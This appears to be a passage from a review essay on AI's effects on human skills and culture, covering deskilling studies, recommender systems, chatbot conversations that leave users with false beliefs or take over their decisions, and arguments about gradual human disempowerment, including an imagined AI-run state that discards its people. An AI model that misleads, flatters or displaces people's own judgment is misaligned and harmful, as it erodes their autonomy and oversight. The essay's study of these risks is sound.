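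At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But adults can learn less when AI does the work for them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use AI averaged about 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged about 67 per cent. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write code, although people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn.

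All three studies measured what people knew within hours or weeks. None followed the students until they became teachers, so the 17 per cent loss is not reliable evidence about later generations. Schools can also see exam results and change how students use the tools, so the harm is more likely to build up where nobody tests people without AI.

### What happened to doctors' skill

Medicine has some of the first evidence on how AI affects skills people already had. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1 per cent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 per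 cent when they did not.

A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found adenomas when working without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors at four centres found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, but its plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

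The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen. But patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

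Even if the Polish result is right, patients might still be better off with AI. If AI raises detection by 12.5 points when it is on, as in Denmark, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland, doctors would find more adenomas overall if they used AI in more than about a third of their colonoscopies. This calculation may be too simple because it combines figures from two countries, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains seen in trials.

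Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Losing the ability to find adenomas unaided is a bigger problem, because doctors need that ability to notice when the AI has missed one.

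### Whether people still want to learn

Skills also disappear when nobody thinks they are worth learning. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026 by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they may have become more pessimistic since.

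The survey measured expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Enrolment figures show what students did. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, while the total across all subjects rose slightly. Over two years, computing lost 18 per cent of its undergraduates and 27 per cent of its graduate students.

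Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, which is plausible, but enrolment figures alone can't establish the cause. Computing enrolment had grown unusually fast for years, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who also have to consider visas. If numbers fell by 12 per cent every year for a decade, only about 28 per cent of the students would remain. One year's fall is a poor reason to expect such a long decline, especially since, if employers still needed programmers, a shortage would raise pay and attract students back.

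On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The declaration is expert opinion rather than a measurement of harm. But it fits the worry that AI could weaken how mathematical knowledge is passed on, because students learn mathematics largely by struggling with problems, and a famous open problem gives them a reason to start.

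A belief about AI can change what people learn before AI itself does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares such beliefs to a bank run. Even a sound bank fails if its customers all withdraw their money because they think it will fail. Similarly, if students decide, before anyone has tested the idea, that the world will no longer need mathematicians, there may be few people left in twenty years who can explain an AI system's proof.

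### What feeds and chatbots let through

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, affect selection without creating anything. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter's "who to follow" feature mostly helped users who were already popular. A 2006 experiment suggests why this matters. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger, and separate groups ended up with different hits. The best songs rarely did badly, but otherwise a song's success depended a lot on luck.

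Companies usually design these systems to keep people clicking, which may not match what people want to see. When Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed, 62 per cent of the algorithm's political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. But seeing different posts does not necessarily change people's beliefs. Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the sites and saw different material, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

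Chatbots can be stricter gatekeepers than search engines, because they often give one answer instead of a page of links. People also influence chatbots, because companies ask users which answers they like and train their models partly on the replies. As a result, answers that please people become more common.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions that ought to reflect their values. In some, for example, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's text word for word. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, that rate could still mean nearly a million severe cases a week, though the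 rate may differ for other companies' chatbots.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards.

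A longer-term worry is that future models may learn from text written by earlier ones. In experiments where models were repeatedly trained this way, rare material disappeared and the output narrowed, an effect called model collapse. People who read and imitate AI text might narrow their own culture in the same way. This remains a conjecture, because people also learn from each other, from older books and from their own experience.

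### Why people might choose the worse way to use AI

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled what could happen over many rounds of learning with AI. They distinguished using AI as a complement, where a person asks for suggestions but still does most of the work, from using it as a substitute, where the AI produces most of the result.

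Zhong and colleagues' model extends Henrich's equation, in which α is the typical loss in copying the master and β is the spread of results. They assume that AI reduces both, and that substitution reduces them more than complementary use does. In one simulation, complementary use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both. The table applies these cuts to the earlier example of a hard craft, with α = 9, β = 1 and 10,000 people.

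| How everyone uses AI | How far the average learner falls short of the master | Change in average skill per round |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.42 | +0.79 |
| As a complement | 6.65 | +2.10 |
| As a substitute | 4.21 | +0.39 |

Individuals do best by using AI as a substitute, which brings them about 2.4 points closer to the master than using it as a complement. But a group in which everyone does this improves only half as fast as a group without AI, because few learners do anything different enough to surpass the master. In the simulation, groups that used AI as a complement started behind groups that used it as a substitute but overtook them after 18 rounds. When people could copy the habits of anyone in the population, though, substitution always took over, because its users looked more skilled at any given moment.

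The result depends heavily on the assumed percentages, which Zhong and colleagues vary between simulations. If substitution still halved α but cut β by less than about a third, it would be better for the group than complementary use. Substitution could also slow the decline of a craft that is dying out. With only 1,000 people, average skill in the example falls by 1.52 points a round without AI and by 0.76 with substitution.

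AI suggestions in Dong and Yakura's experiment made metaphors more alike while raising individual ratings, which they see as support for the model. But for the group to slow down, its best results have to get worse, and that did not happen with the metaphors. Among native speakers, even the metaphors near the top of the range became somewhat more novel. The raters judged each metaphor separately, so they may not have noticed when many writers had the same idea. A much better test would have new writers build on the best earlier work. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and that AI might speed up human learning or improve enough to restore the lost variety.

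### What competition between groups would reward

Zhong and colleagues suggest that competition between groups could solve the problem. Suppose two design firms use AI differently, and employees mostly copy colleagues in their own firm. The firm that uses AI as a complement has time to build better skills, and eventually the other firm imitates it. In a simulation with three groups, complementary use spread when 85 per cent of contacts were within a group. But when they repeated the simulation with different settings, complementary use spread reliably only when that share was above about 90 per cent.

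Few real groups are that closed. Designers change jobs and read the same websites, and many use the same AI model. Dong and Yakura compare this shared model to a very persuasive neighbour whom everyone knows. They also note that models from different companies often give similar answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend more specialised models and more varied training data.

Some historical evidence supports competition between partly separate groups. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* describes one explanation for the Industrial Revolution, which is that Europe had many rival states but a common scholarly culture. A thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another country and keep writing to the same colleagues. Rulers also competed for skilled painters, engineers and musicians, which gave them a reason to treat such people well.

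Competition might have the opposite effect once AI does most of the work. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two states that are run by AI and in which people contribute little to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the other spends less on people and more on technology. The second becomes more powerful, may conquer the first, and may eventually decide to do without people.

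Such a gap could grow quickly. Suppose two states start at the same size. If the first reinvests half its output and grows by 5 per cent a year, and the second reinvests nine-tenths and grows by 9 per cent, the second will be about six and a half times as large as the first after 50 years. This assumes that money spent on people produces nothing, which is false today because healthy and educated people produce more.

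The two arguments differ on where a group's skill comes from. In the model of Zhong and colleagues, all improvement comes from people, so a group that neglects human learning falls behind. In the two-state example, machines supply the skill, so a group can neglect people and still win. Mathematics in 2026 falls between these cases, since AI finds major proofs but people still choose most of the problems.

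Vallinder lists migration as one way groups compete, and migration has often favoured places where people live well. A state gains from immigrants mainly because they work and have ideas, so it would have less reason to attract them if machines could do the work and produce the ideas. But small, rich countries have survived for centuries beside much larger ones, and states can agree to limit their rivalry. The two-state story is an extrapolation from evolutionary theory, and nobody has observed a modern state that could do without its people.

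### If institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper, extend this worry to society as a whole. They call it gradual disempowerment. Their argument has these steps:

1. People control the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A culture that ruins its followers tends to lose them.
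3. AI could replace people in each of these roles, because it does the work better or more cheaply.
4. The systems would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to correct them.
5. Losses in one area would add to losses in another. A company that no longer needs workers could use its profits to influence laws, for instance, and AI-made media could persuade people to accept them.

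No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each system do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent it. They think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

Studies of lost skills and homogenisation don't establish any of this, because a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas without AI can still vote and earn a salary. Oil states are a closer parallel, since their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing citizens' work. Many are autocratic, and some political scientists think oil is part of the reason. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government that needs its citizens' work less does not always stop serving them.

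Vallinder describes a more direct way rulers depend on people. Coups and revolutions have usually needed soldiers or officials to change sides. If AI systems loyal to the government replaced these people, a revolt could lose the support it needs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the main objections. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and AI could invest their money. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. People would still decide which films and books to pay for, even if AI made them all. A president with an honest AI adviser would presumably hear about the danger in time to act. The paper therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people's hands, unless AI systems pursue goals of their own.

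Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no wages to fall back on, unlike a worker who loses her savings. They add that culture shapes what people want to buy, so consumer choice is a weak defence against media that influence those wants. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money.

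The example of the King supports the argument less than it seems to, because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through a slow, unnoticed drift. Even so, the objections offer little comfort to most people, because humanity would literally still have a decisive role if a few thousand owners kept control of AI, even though nearly everyone had lost theirs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Someone who lets a good surgeon decide during an operation is still exercising control over their life. This is a fair point about AI that reliably serves people's interests. But patients can choose a surgeon because other doctors train, inspect and sometimes dismiss surgeons. People would need enough knowledge of their own, or reliable independent AI systems, to oversee the AI that governs them in the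 same way.

Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and hardly any that correct them, as if people would watch their own decline without forming parties, striking or fighting back. The Fields medallists have already begun to object, which supports this criticism. But resistance works partly because people are needed, and AI may remove that need. A strike by train drivers can stop a city today, but if trains drive themselves, the drivers will have to rely on votes, courts and public sympathy.
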